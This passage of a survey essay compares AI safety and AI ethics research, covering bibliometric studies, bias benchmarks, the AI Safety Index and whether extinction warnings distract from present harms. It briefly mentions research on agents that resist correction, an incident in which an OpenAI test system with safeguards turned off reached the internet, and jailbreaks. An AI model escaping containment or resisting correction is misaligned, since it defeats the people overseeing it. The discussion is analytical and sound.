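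The fields also differ in their methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor chains of thought for signs of trouble, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics research that does this. Both methods could be useful for the same system, such as a hiring model that writes out its reasons for rejecting applicants. It matters whether those are the real reasons, and the applicants may know best which reasons they would need to see in order to appeal.

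Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe seven concerns that the fields share, although researchers often approach them differently:

| Shared concern | Usual emphasis in AI ethics | Usual emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Understanding, monitoring and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Wrong assumptions about what a system should do or can do | Failures of communication between people and systems, and bias that appears in real use | Mistakes in specifying what the system must do |
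| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair and equal outcomes | Low performance, misuse and uncontrolled abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Unknown training data | Copyright, illegal content and where the data came from | What the model memorises and how well it handles new cases |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether a fair system remains fair | Whether performance gets worse |
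| Malicious use | Unethical commands, jailbreaks and corrupted training data | Jailbreaks and corrupted training data |

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can share a concern without doing the same work. For example, a face-recognition program trained on daylight photographs may get worse at night. A safety researcher who measured only the average loss of accuracy could miss differences between groups of people like those *Gender Shades* found.

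The comparison depends heavily on one person's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put the papers in random order and shuffled the list of categories for each one, so fatigue and habit should have had less effect. But no second person classified the same papers, so we don't know how often another reader would have chosen differently. Titles and abstracts also leave things out, so a safety paper that tests a new method for bias but doesn't mention this in the abstract won't count as work on bias.

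### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

To see how the fields have changed, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

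The average similarity between the fields has increased over the years, and safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. Safety researchers may have become more interested in ethics. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the recent increase may come from AI writing tools, which could make scientific prose more uniform.

The apparent movement towards ethics may have other explanations. Researchers in both fields now write about language models, so a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot and a paper on its racial stereotypes share many words that papers on robots and on lending programs would not. The source of the safety papers also changed, which may account for part of the movement. The collection includes 383 papers from an earlier review, whose search ended in November 2023, and later safety papers come only from the websites of selected laboratories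 and individuals.

### What peer-reviewed safety research is about

That earlier review covers mostly peer-reviewed work, and very little of that work is about human extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It added papers connected by citation to 11 influential ones. From about 2,800 candidates, it kept 383 that had a clear safety motive and were useful beyond one narrow application.

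They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when a program misreads a blurred picture or learns from mislabelled examples. Other groups covered opaque systems, bad specifications, attacks, and agents that do something dangerous while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included mathematical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, along with the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

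Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the prevention of existential risk and continues the older tradition of engineering safe aircraft, medicines and power stations. This is probably right for the peer-reviewed literature, but their method made this conclusion more likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy data. The review also leaves out online forums and most preprints, where researchers discuss existential risk much more, and a survey of those sources might have found nearly the opposite.

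None of the eight types is bias or discrimination, although some of the papers discuss ethical principles and privacy. Most of the work in this review is about neither bias nor extinction, so a focus on extinction may not be why most of it leaves out bias. A researcher who makes image classifiers more reliable, for example, may leave out bias because it isn't the fault they are trying to fix.

### Whether bias is neglected

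People who say bias is neglected may be thinking of researchers in general, AI safety researchers or AI companies. Researchers in general don't seem to neglect it. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more pure ethics papers than pure safety papers, and discrimination is the most common subject in the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected.

The two totals are nearly equal partly because of which conferences Roytburg and Miller included. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, about a fifth. AI safety has no comparable conference, and the study excluded preprints. We can therefore conclude that bias has a large academic literature, but not that ethics and safety receive equal effort.

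The charge of neglecting bias is more accurate for AI safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe methods for understanding and reducing bias as "lacking" in the safety papers. We would expect this if the two fields had divided the work between them. The gap does no harm if safety researchers can use methods from AI ethics, but it may if a problem requires both kinds of expertise, or if safety researchers advise a government that wrongly assumes they cover everything.

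Roytburg and Miller think the division has already affected policy, and give international AI safety reports as an example of work that largely neglects bias and fairness. This is exaggerated, since the 2025 report they cite discusses bias alongside loss of control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly covers fairness and safety in one chapter on responsible AI, though in separate sections.

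For AI companies, the most obvious evidence is in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the results of its tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published results on the bias benchmark BBQ, so they don't ignore the subject. But a good BBQ score can hide a clear pattern of bias. In the ambiguous version, where the right answer is always "can't tell", the usual bias score is

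(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1),

where the share counts only answers that name someone. Suppose a model gets 950 out of 1,000 questions right, and 40 of its 50 errors follow a stereotype. The score is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, which looks close to perfect even though four out of five errors go in the same direction.

BBQ also uses multiple-choice questions. A model that avoids stereotypes in this format might still give worse advice to people with certain names, or recommend lower salaries for women during a long conversation. To find such problems, researchers have to imitate real use, for example by sending the same request many times and changing only the name.

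The tests in a system card take very different amounts of work, so counting them doesn't show a company's priorities. A program can run thousands of BBQ bias questions without human help. In a human uplift trial, researchers have to recruit and supervise participants to compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system. A card with ten bias scores and one weapons uplift trial could therefore represent far more work on weapons than on bias. The company could also have done more work on bias than on weapons, because it may reduce bias during training or study it in a separate team without mentioning this in the card.

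### How researchers and companies divide misuse

Neither field covers all of misuse. In Roytburg and Miller's lists, "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization" are safety keywords, "deepfakes", "online harassment" and "hate speech" are ethics keywords, and fraud is on neither list. A paper on detecting fake intimate images will therefore usually count as ethics research and a paper on detecting requests for weapons as safety research, although both might involve training the same kind of classifier.

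Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a less clear division between the fields. They list impersonation with synthetic identities among the risks in ethics papers and malicious deepfakes among those in safety papers. But ethics researchers have covered malicious use only briefly and mostly since 2024. Safety researchers who study particular applications focus on robots, cyberattacks, weapons and political destabilisation.

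Everyday misuse may therefore be less central to either field than bias is to ethics. This doesn't prove that researchers neglect it. Banks and computer-security specialists have studied fraud for decades, and criminologists study harassment, but neither bibliometric study was designed to collect their work. Someone who wants to know how AI is changing fraud can't expect to find the answer in AI safety and AI ethics research alone.

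The harm is well documented. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's international report, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent as established forms of misuse. By contrast, a successful attack with an AI-designed pathogen is still a forecast.

Companies have nevertheless put biological and cyber misuse at the centre of their safety policies, while fraud, harassment and fake images mostly fall to trust-and-safety teams, which write and enforce the rules for users. One reason is the size of the possible harm. Another is that advice on making a pathogen more contagious requires unusual knowledge, so a developer can test for it before release and train the model to refuse. Fraud mostly requires ordinary abilities. An email that asks a customer to pay an overdue invoice is criminal only if the invoice doesn't exist,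 and the model may have no way to check. A company is more likely to catch the fraud by noticing that one account has sent the same email to 50,000 people.

This is a good reason to give fraud to a team that monitors use, but it doesn't apply to every kind of everyday misuse. A developer can test before release whether an image generator will undress a woman in a photograph, as Grok did, because the harm is clear without knowing the user's wider plans. A company that relies only on enforcement after release to deal with such images may be choosing to leave out a safeguard it could have built.

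Cyber misuse has also become much more urgent, which may partly explain the attention it gets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national-security grounds.

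### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 4 June. They graded current harms and existential safety as separate areas. A third area, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, human uplift trials, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

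| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | F |
| xAI | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. On the index's scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, the average grade is about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety. We might have expected existential safety to get the higher grades if companies were neglecting current harms out of concern about extinction.

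But the grades don't measure effort. The experts judged each area against an absolute standard, and nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people. A company could spend twice as much on existential safety as on current harms and still deserve a lower grade for existential safety. It could also do well on a benchmark of current harms because the problem had become easy.

Comparing current harms with risk assessment is more informative about misuse, because companies can already do most of what both areas require. The pattern does not hold in this comparison. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did better on risk assessment, while Anthropic, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did better on current harms. The index therefore does not support the idea that companies in general handle catastrophic misuse better than everyday harm.

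The name "current harms" is also broader than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute used nine indicators for this area:

- four sets of benchmarks, two from Stanford, one called TrustLLM and one from the Center for AI Safety;
- protection against users who remove a model's safeguards by training it further;
- watermarking, which puts hidden marks in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it;
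- user privacy;
- the company's response to major safety incidents;
- military use.

None of these indicators is specifically about bias. Some of the benchmarks test for it, and one of the Stanford collections contains BBQ, but they also test many other things. Anthropic's B− is therefore not a grade for fairness, and a company could improve its grade without doing anything about discrimination. Fraud and harassment don't have their own indicators either, although watermarks may help people recognise fake images.

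The last two indicators on the list were new in this edition, so we should be careful when comparing the grades for current harms with earlier ones. Companies also did badly in the previous edition, when few grades rose above a C, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute added the indicator on incidents as lawsuits over chatbots increased. Families have sued companies including OpenAI and Google for wrongful death, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users killed themselves. The indicator gives companies some reason to improve how they respond to incidents, but the courts will have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to any particular death.

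Current harms can be catastrophic, so separating current from existential risk is not the same as separating small harms from large ones. Under the indicator on military use, the experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The institute also describes Amodei's response when asked about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he didn't know how the system had been used, but said that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. If an AI system did contribute, the deaths would exceed the figure of 50 in OpenAI's governance framework.

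Companies' openness may also have affected their grades. Only five companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The experts had to rely on public evidence for Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A company that worked hard on everyday misuse but published nothing about it could get a low grade. The institute's focus on large-scale risks may also have influenced its choice of indicators, although one of the experts leads a group that also campaigns on algorithmic bias.

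### Comparisons that public data can't support

None of the index's 37 indicators measures the budget or number of staff for a particular kind of harm. System cards and counts of papers also do not show whether OpenAI spends more on preventing biological attacks than on preventing fraud, or whether Anthropic has more people working on bias than on sabotage by AI systems. A claim that a company spends ten times as much on catastrophic risk as on bias would need evidence from inside the company.

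Paper counts are a poor measure of funding. A legal scholar may write a paper on housing discrimination with only a laptop, while a paper on deceptive models may take 30 engineers and thousands of processors, yet each counts as one paper. Grants are easier to trace, but funders use different categories, and some grants pay for methods useful to both fields.

Even someone who has seen a company's accounts can't divide some of its work between everyday misuse and catastrophic risk. Suppose a company pays engineers to build software that detects harmful requests, and the software blocks 100,000 attempts at fraud and five attempts to get help with a pathogen. By the number of requests, almost all of the money went to everyday misuse. But if the company would never have built the software without the danger of a pandemic, it could reasonably count the whole cost as work on catastrophic risk.

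Even with better figures, it would be unclear how much work each harm deserves. A company could spend the same amount on bias and on biological misuse and neglect both, or spend very little on one because a cheap remedy already worked. Outsiders would need to know how much one more engineer on each team could achieve, and the companies themselves may not know this. Companies could at least publish the staff time and computing power used for each group of tests in a system card, so that readers could tell whether the work behind a short section on bias took an afternoon or several months.

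## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms

Many people who work on bias or fraud object that only a small share of safety research deals with their subject, and also that warnings about extinction take attention, money or legislation away from the harm AI does now. The second objection combines at least five separate claims, and evidence about one may have no bearing on the others.

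### Who makes the claim

Gebru has argued since 2023 that talk of extinction is a distraction, and she repeated this in several interviews in the autumn of 2026. In September she told WIRED that she objected to stories about AI models that "went rogue". "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon. Her point was that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly.

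In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing their systems as superintelligent when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. She thinks they are lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made a similar case. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that the idea lets a small and rather uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in Noema the same year, warned that regulators, the public and AI researchers could lose sight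 of problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on *Gender Shades*, was concerned about where money and legislators' attention would go.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a milder version of the claim in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He says that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but he has "1,000 other things" on his mind, including the damage AI is doing to schools and its effect on jobs. He fears that people who panic about extinction won't be able to talk about anything else. His position shows that someone can think warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms without thinking that the danger is imaginary or that the companies are dishonest.

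| What the warnings are supposed to do | Who holds this | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the public less concerned about present harms | Noema's essay | Contradicted, at least for people who read a few headlines |
| Take news coverage from present harms | Mollick | Untested |
| Take research money | Buolamwini | Untested, though some grants from 2023 point the other way |
| Take legislators' attention | Buolamwini, Noema's essay | Contradicted if it means that laws on present harms stop; untested if it means that there are fewer of them |
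| Help companies avoid accountability | Gebru, Nature's editors | Supported in that executives argue for self-regulation; untested as to whether the warnings help them get it |

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

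Each experiment compared four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the groups' answers.

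Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely it is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate risks, those who read them should rate these risks lower than the control group does.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
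|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
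| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, we would expect about three to be significant by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted p-values correct for this.

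Six of the seven results for immediate risks are increases, though only one is significant. The exception is the second study's drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly misses significance. The drop isn't trivial, since it covers nearly 5% of the range from 1 to 10. But the third study had more participants and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the effect there was probably between a drop of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. So extinction headlines might slightly reduce how serious people think immediate harms are, but a large reduction is unlikely.

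People were also more worried about immediate risks than existential ones to begin with. Even after reading about extinction, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks, and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect an individual reader, but they don't test the competition for attention that worries Mollick. Participants rated each risk separately and could rate them all highly, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time. The control group read nothing, but in real life a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring. A better test would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate risks. Five headlines may also have less effect than several weeks of alarming news.

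*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also cautious when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A LessWrong essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

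### Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the media give extinction far more attention than better-founded concerns. They compared the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in with the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few weeks later. In their view, Coxon got orders of magnitude more coverage.

They think this is easy to explain. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone understands what it would mean to die. Safety researchers had also been frustrated that the public ignored the break-in, so they were eager to talk to journalists once Coxon gave them the chance. And many people were shocked to learn that executives who take the risk of extinction seriously are still racing to build the technology.

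The difference in attention is probably real. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 million accounts on X reacted to the warning, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who hadn't known that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction. But nobody seems to have published a count of the news stories about either event, and the reach of a post on X is a poor substitute for one, so "orders of magnitude" is an impression.

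Even if the impression is right, Coxon's warning may not have drawn coverage away from anything. The break-in was public weeks before he resigned, so he can't have displaced the first reports about it. He may even have revived the story, since he pointed to the break-in when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

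The break-in is also an odd example of a present harm, since safety researchers worry about it largely because they fear losing control of more capable systems. To test Mollick's claim, we would need to know what happened to coverage of jobs and schools, and for Gebru's we would need to look at discrimination.

The result could depend on whether researchers counted stories about present harms or measured their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper prints 40 stories about AI in a normal week, 10 of them about present harms. After a warning about extinction, it prints 80, of which 12 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 25% to 15%, but there are two more of them. Something like this is quite possible, because AI takes up little of the public's attention. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. Extra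 stories about extinction could therefore replace stories about sport or taxes rather than stories about biased hiring.

Some evidence suggests that present harms and extinction get attention together. After the warnings of spring 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" went up, though ChatGPT had also made people more curious about AI in general. Fortune points out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, his warning had little public backlash against the technology to build on. If Coxon reached more people because many of them were already angry about AI, concern about present harms helped the extinction warning spread.

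Whom journalists treat as experts may matter more than which subject they cover. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complained that journalists treated people from the industry as the authorities on AI and put its critics in a "sceptics box". Nature raised a similar objection in 2023. Researchers could test the complaint by counting whom journalists quote. The coverage may still have been useful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks constant talk of extinction has made things worse, but he liked that Coxon's posts revealed what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

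### Research money

Some of the best-known organisations working on present harms from AI received more money after the spring of 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. This suggests that warnings of catastrophe may not have taken money from such work. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, so the yearly amount rose from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms from AI.

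These figures are weak evidence. Foundations may take months to approve a grant, so they could have made some of these decisions before the warnings became prominent. The grants might also have been larger without the warnings. And because the figures are from 2023, they don't cover what donors did after Coxon resigned.

Whether work on catastrophic risk takes money from research on present harms probably depends on the funder. If a donor who wants to prevent extinction would otherwise have funded research on pandemics, AI ethics loses no funding when the donor chooses AI safety. But if a public agency has a fixed budget for AI and moves a tenth of it to catastrophic risk, its funding for other AI research has to shrink. A proper test would follow funders that support both kinds of work and check whether their grants for research on bias fell after they started a programme on catastrophic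 risk.

### Laws and legislators' time

Legislators have passed laws on both kinds of harm in the same session. In 2025, California adopted SB 53, on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU AI Act covers both discrimination and loss of control.

President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini, who was worried that month about what legislators were paying attention to, called the order "quite comprehensive".

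*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a view from the British House of Lords that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although a catastrophe can't be ruled out. The paper also argues that people in rich countries who prioritize existential risk may ignore the suffering AI already causes in poorer ones. Laws in California and Europe are weak evidence against this argument, since they mostly protect people who live there.

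Some evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe do draw attention away from present harms. At the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those issues. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, who wanted reining in the leading AI companies to be "our top priority". Doing so might well delay other bills on AI, though one member's demand doesn't show how Congress spends its time.

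According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, Gebru also expects politicians' haste to produce badly written laws. She thinks they rely on company press releases when they should ask independent mathematicians, and that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter. Haste could have this effect even if the number of laws on present harms never fell.

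In an interview with CNN, she blamed another way of talking about AI, as a rivalry between countries. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her view that this rivalry pushes discrimination and the power of large companies into the background, and takes decisions about AI out of public debate. Her view fits what happened to the UK's AI institute better than the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. The government dropped bias from the institute's focus in favour of national security and crime, and its stated reasons had little to do with fear of extinction.

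Researchers could test whether warnings of catastrophe slow down laws on present harms by comparing similar legislatures, such as US states that took up frontier AI and states that didn't. They would need to count hearings and failed bills as well as the laws that passed. For now, we know only that legislators can address both frontier AI and present harms.

### The charge that companies benefit

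Alexander replied in October 2026 to people who think AI companies talk about extinction for their own profit. He identified several versions of this charge. One is that the warnings are advertising, because a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that companies want to draw attention away from the harm they do now. The most popular version is that they want regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. If only a few large companies seem responsible enough to handle a dangerous technology, the government might shut out their competitors.

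Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine able to destroy humanity also looks like it deserves a huge share of society's resources. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises a BBC article in which Bender argues that companies say "look over here" so that people won't notice environmental damage and exploited workers. Gebru told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture".

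Alexander considers all of these stories "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

*Experts outside the companies are just as worried.* He cites Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics. He also mentions people who were willing to give up money to speak freely, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

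This is strong evidence that the fear didn't begin as a marketing plan and that people like Kokotajlo are sincere. It is weaker evidence that the companies are sincere, since an executive can use a fear that independent experts hold. The survey also can't show that outsiders are "just as" concerned as company staff unless someone compares the two groups' answers.

*The companies' leaders worried about catastrophe before they founded the companies.* In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing with Eliezer Yudkowsky whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise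 more money.

Amodei was already concerned in 2013, before there was a product to sell, so he can hardly have invented the concern as marketing. But we can't infer from this why a company publicises the concern now, or why it prefers one policy to another. In Hedley's story, for example, some people at OpenAI evidently wanted safety for its own sake, while others judged the same proposal by what it would do for the business.

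*A plot like this would be "incredibly dumb".* Most businesses don't promote a product by warning that it may kill their customers, and the warnings have led politicians such as Ansari to demand a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, either of which would be very bad for the companies. But Jacobin observes that years of such warnings haven't hurt business. Warning about extinction may be a reasonable gamble for a company that expects only voluntary rules it would help to write, so the argument depends on what the companies expected governments to do.

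Alexander makes it hard to believe that the warnings are simply a trick, and several critics agree with him. Ball thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most people overlook a third possibility, that the warnings are sincere but wrong and bad for safety. The companies' motives don't settle whether the warnings distract people from present harms, since a warning could do so, or fail to, whether or not it is sincere.

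### Who is responsible when an AI system does harm

The effect on companies needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper also cites agreements in which OpenAI seems to have restricted discussion of all kinds of harm. A company using extinction as a distraction would have had little reason to restrict talk about it. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms.

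In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google, also objects that a few large firms want to decide how fast everyone else may develop AI. She thinks a developer can't reasonably tell others to stop while claiming to be the only one responsible enough to continue. This would be a problem even if the risk of extinction were high.

Gebru's comparison with a bridge suggests that the warnings could protect companies by shifting blame. If people describe an AI system as an agent that "went rogue", they may blame the system and forget the people who built it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, explains the Hugging Face break-in without treating the system as a rogue agent. In her account, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the system a route to the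 internet. They could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching.

Mitchell's account is compatible with concern about loss of control, because people could lose control of a company's systems if the company fails to watch them. Safety researchers and Gebru could both conclude that OpenAI needed better security. They are more likely to disagree about whether it makes sense to study the system's goals as well as the company's conduct.

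Researchers could test the effect of the language with an experiment like that of Hoes and Gilardi. One group would read that an AI agent had escaped and attacked a company, and another that OpenAI had left a test system connected to the internet with its safeguards off. Both groups would say how much OpenAI should pay. If the first group named a much smaller amount, that would be good evidence for this part of Gebru's claim. The lawsuits over chatbot users' suicides may provide some evidence too. Warnings of extinction haven't prevented these lawsuits, but nobody yet knows whether the warnings will affect the verdicts.

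## Whether AI safety should be defined by the scale of harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the definition of AI safety shouldn't depend on the size of the harm. Researchers can agree about who is responsible for biased hiring, for example, and still disagree about whether a study of it is safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat this as more than a verbal dispute because a field's boundaries influence which papers researchers read, who judges their work and which experts governments consult.

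### Two conceptions of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the *Safety Conception*, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on a biased loan program as well as work on an engineered pandemic. The main rival is the *Catastrophic Conception*, which limits AI safety wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems.

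They think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but don't follow it in practice. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are applying their *manifest* concept, and the one that determines how they actually classify things their *operative* concept. For example, an editor may believe she chooses stories for their importance, but actually choose the ones with good photographs.

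As evidence, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which begins with accidents, misuse and other harms but then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. They also cite the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, which emphasizes long-term and extreme risks, and a study of the AI safety community that describes its members as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events".

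Most of this evidence is definitions and mission statements, so it shows more about how people describe the field than about what they fund or publish. The peer-reviewed literature is mostly about ordinary reliability, which fits the Catastrophic Conception poorly. But Coefficient Giving's list of 21 research areas omitted fairness, which suggests that some funders apply a narrower concept than the Safety Conception.

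Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a definition to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help reduce the harm AI does.

On the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that methods such as interpretability don't depend on how large the harm is. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, and a definition that covered only the bomb-making instructions would obscure this shared cause. They also reject a third candidate, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

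On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In the *Safe Scenario*, the community ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they can be expected to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. In the *Catastrophic Scenario*, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. They conclude that the second community would probably prevent less harm, because it would automatically give low priority to some useful projects and leave out some useful experts.

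They also see a risk of gatekeeping. Two papers might report the same experiment on a current model, with only one claiming that the result will carry over to future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper would clearly count as safety research.

They conclude that conferences should accept work on social and catastrophic harms together, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also think that funders should consider projects that don't claim to reduce catastrophic risk, and that researchers who study deceptive AI systems should learn from existing work on misinformation.

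### Two objections, and a weaker step

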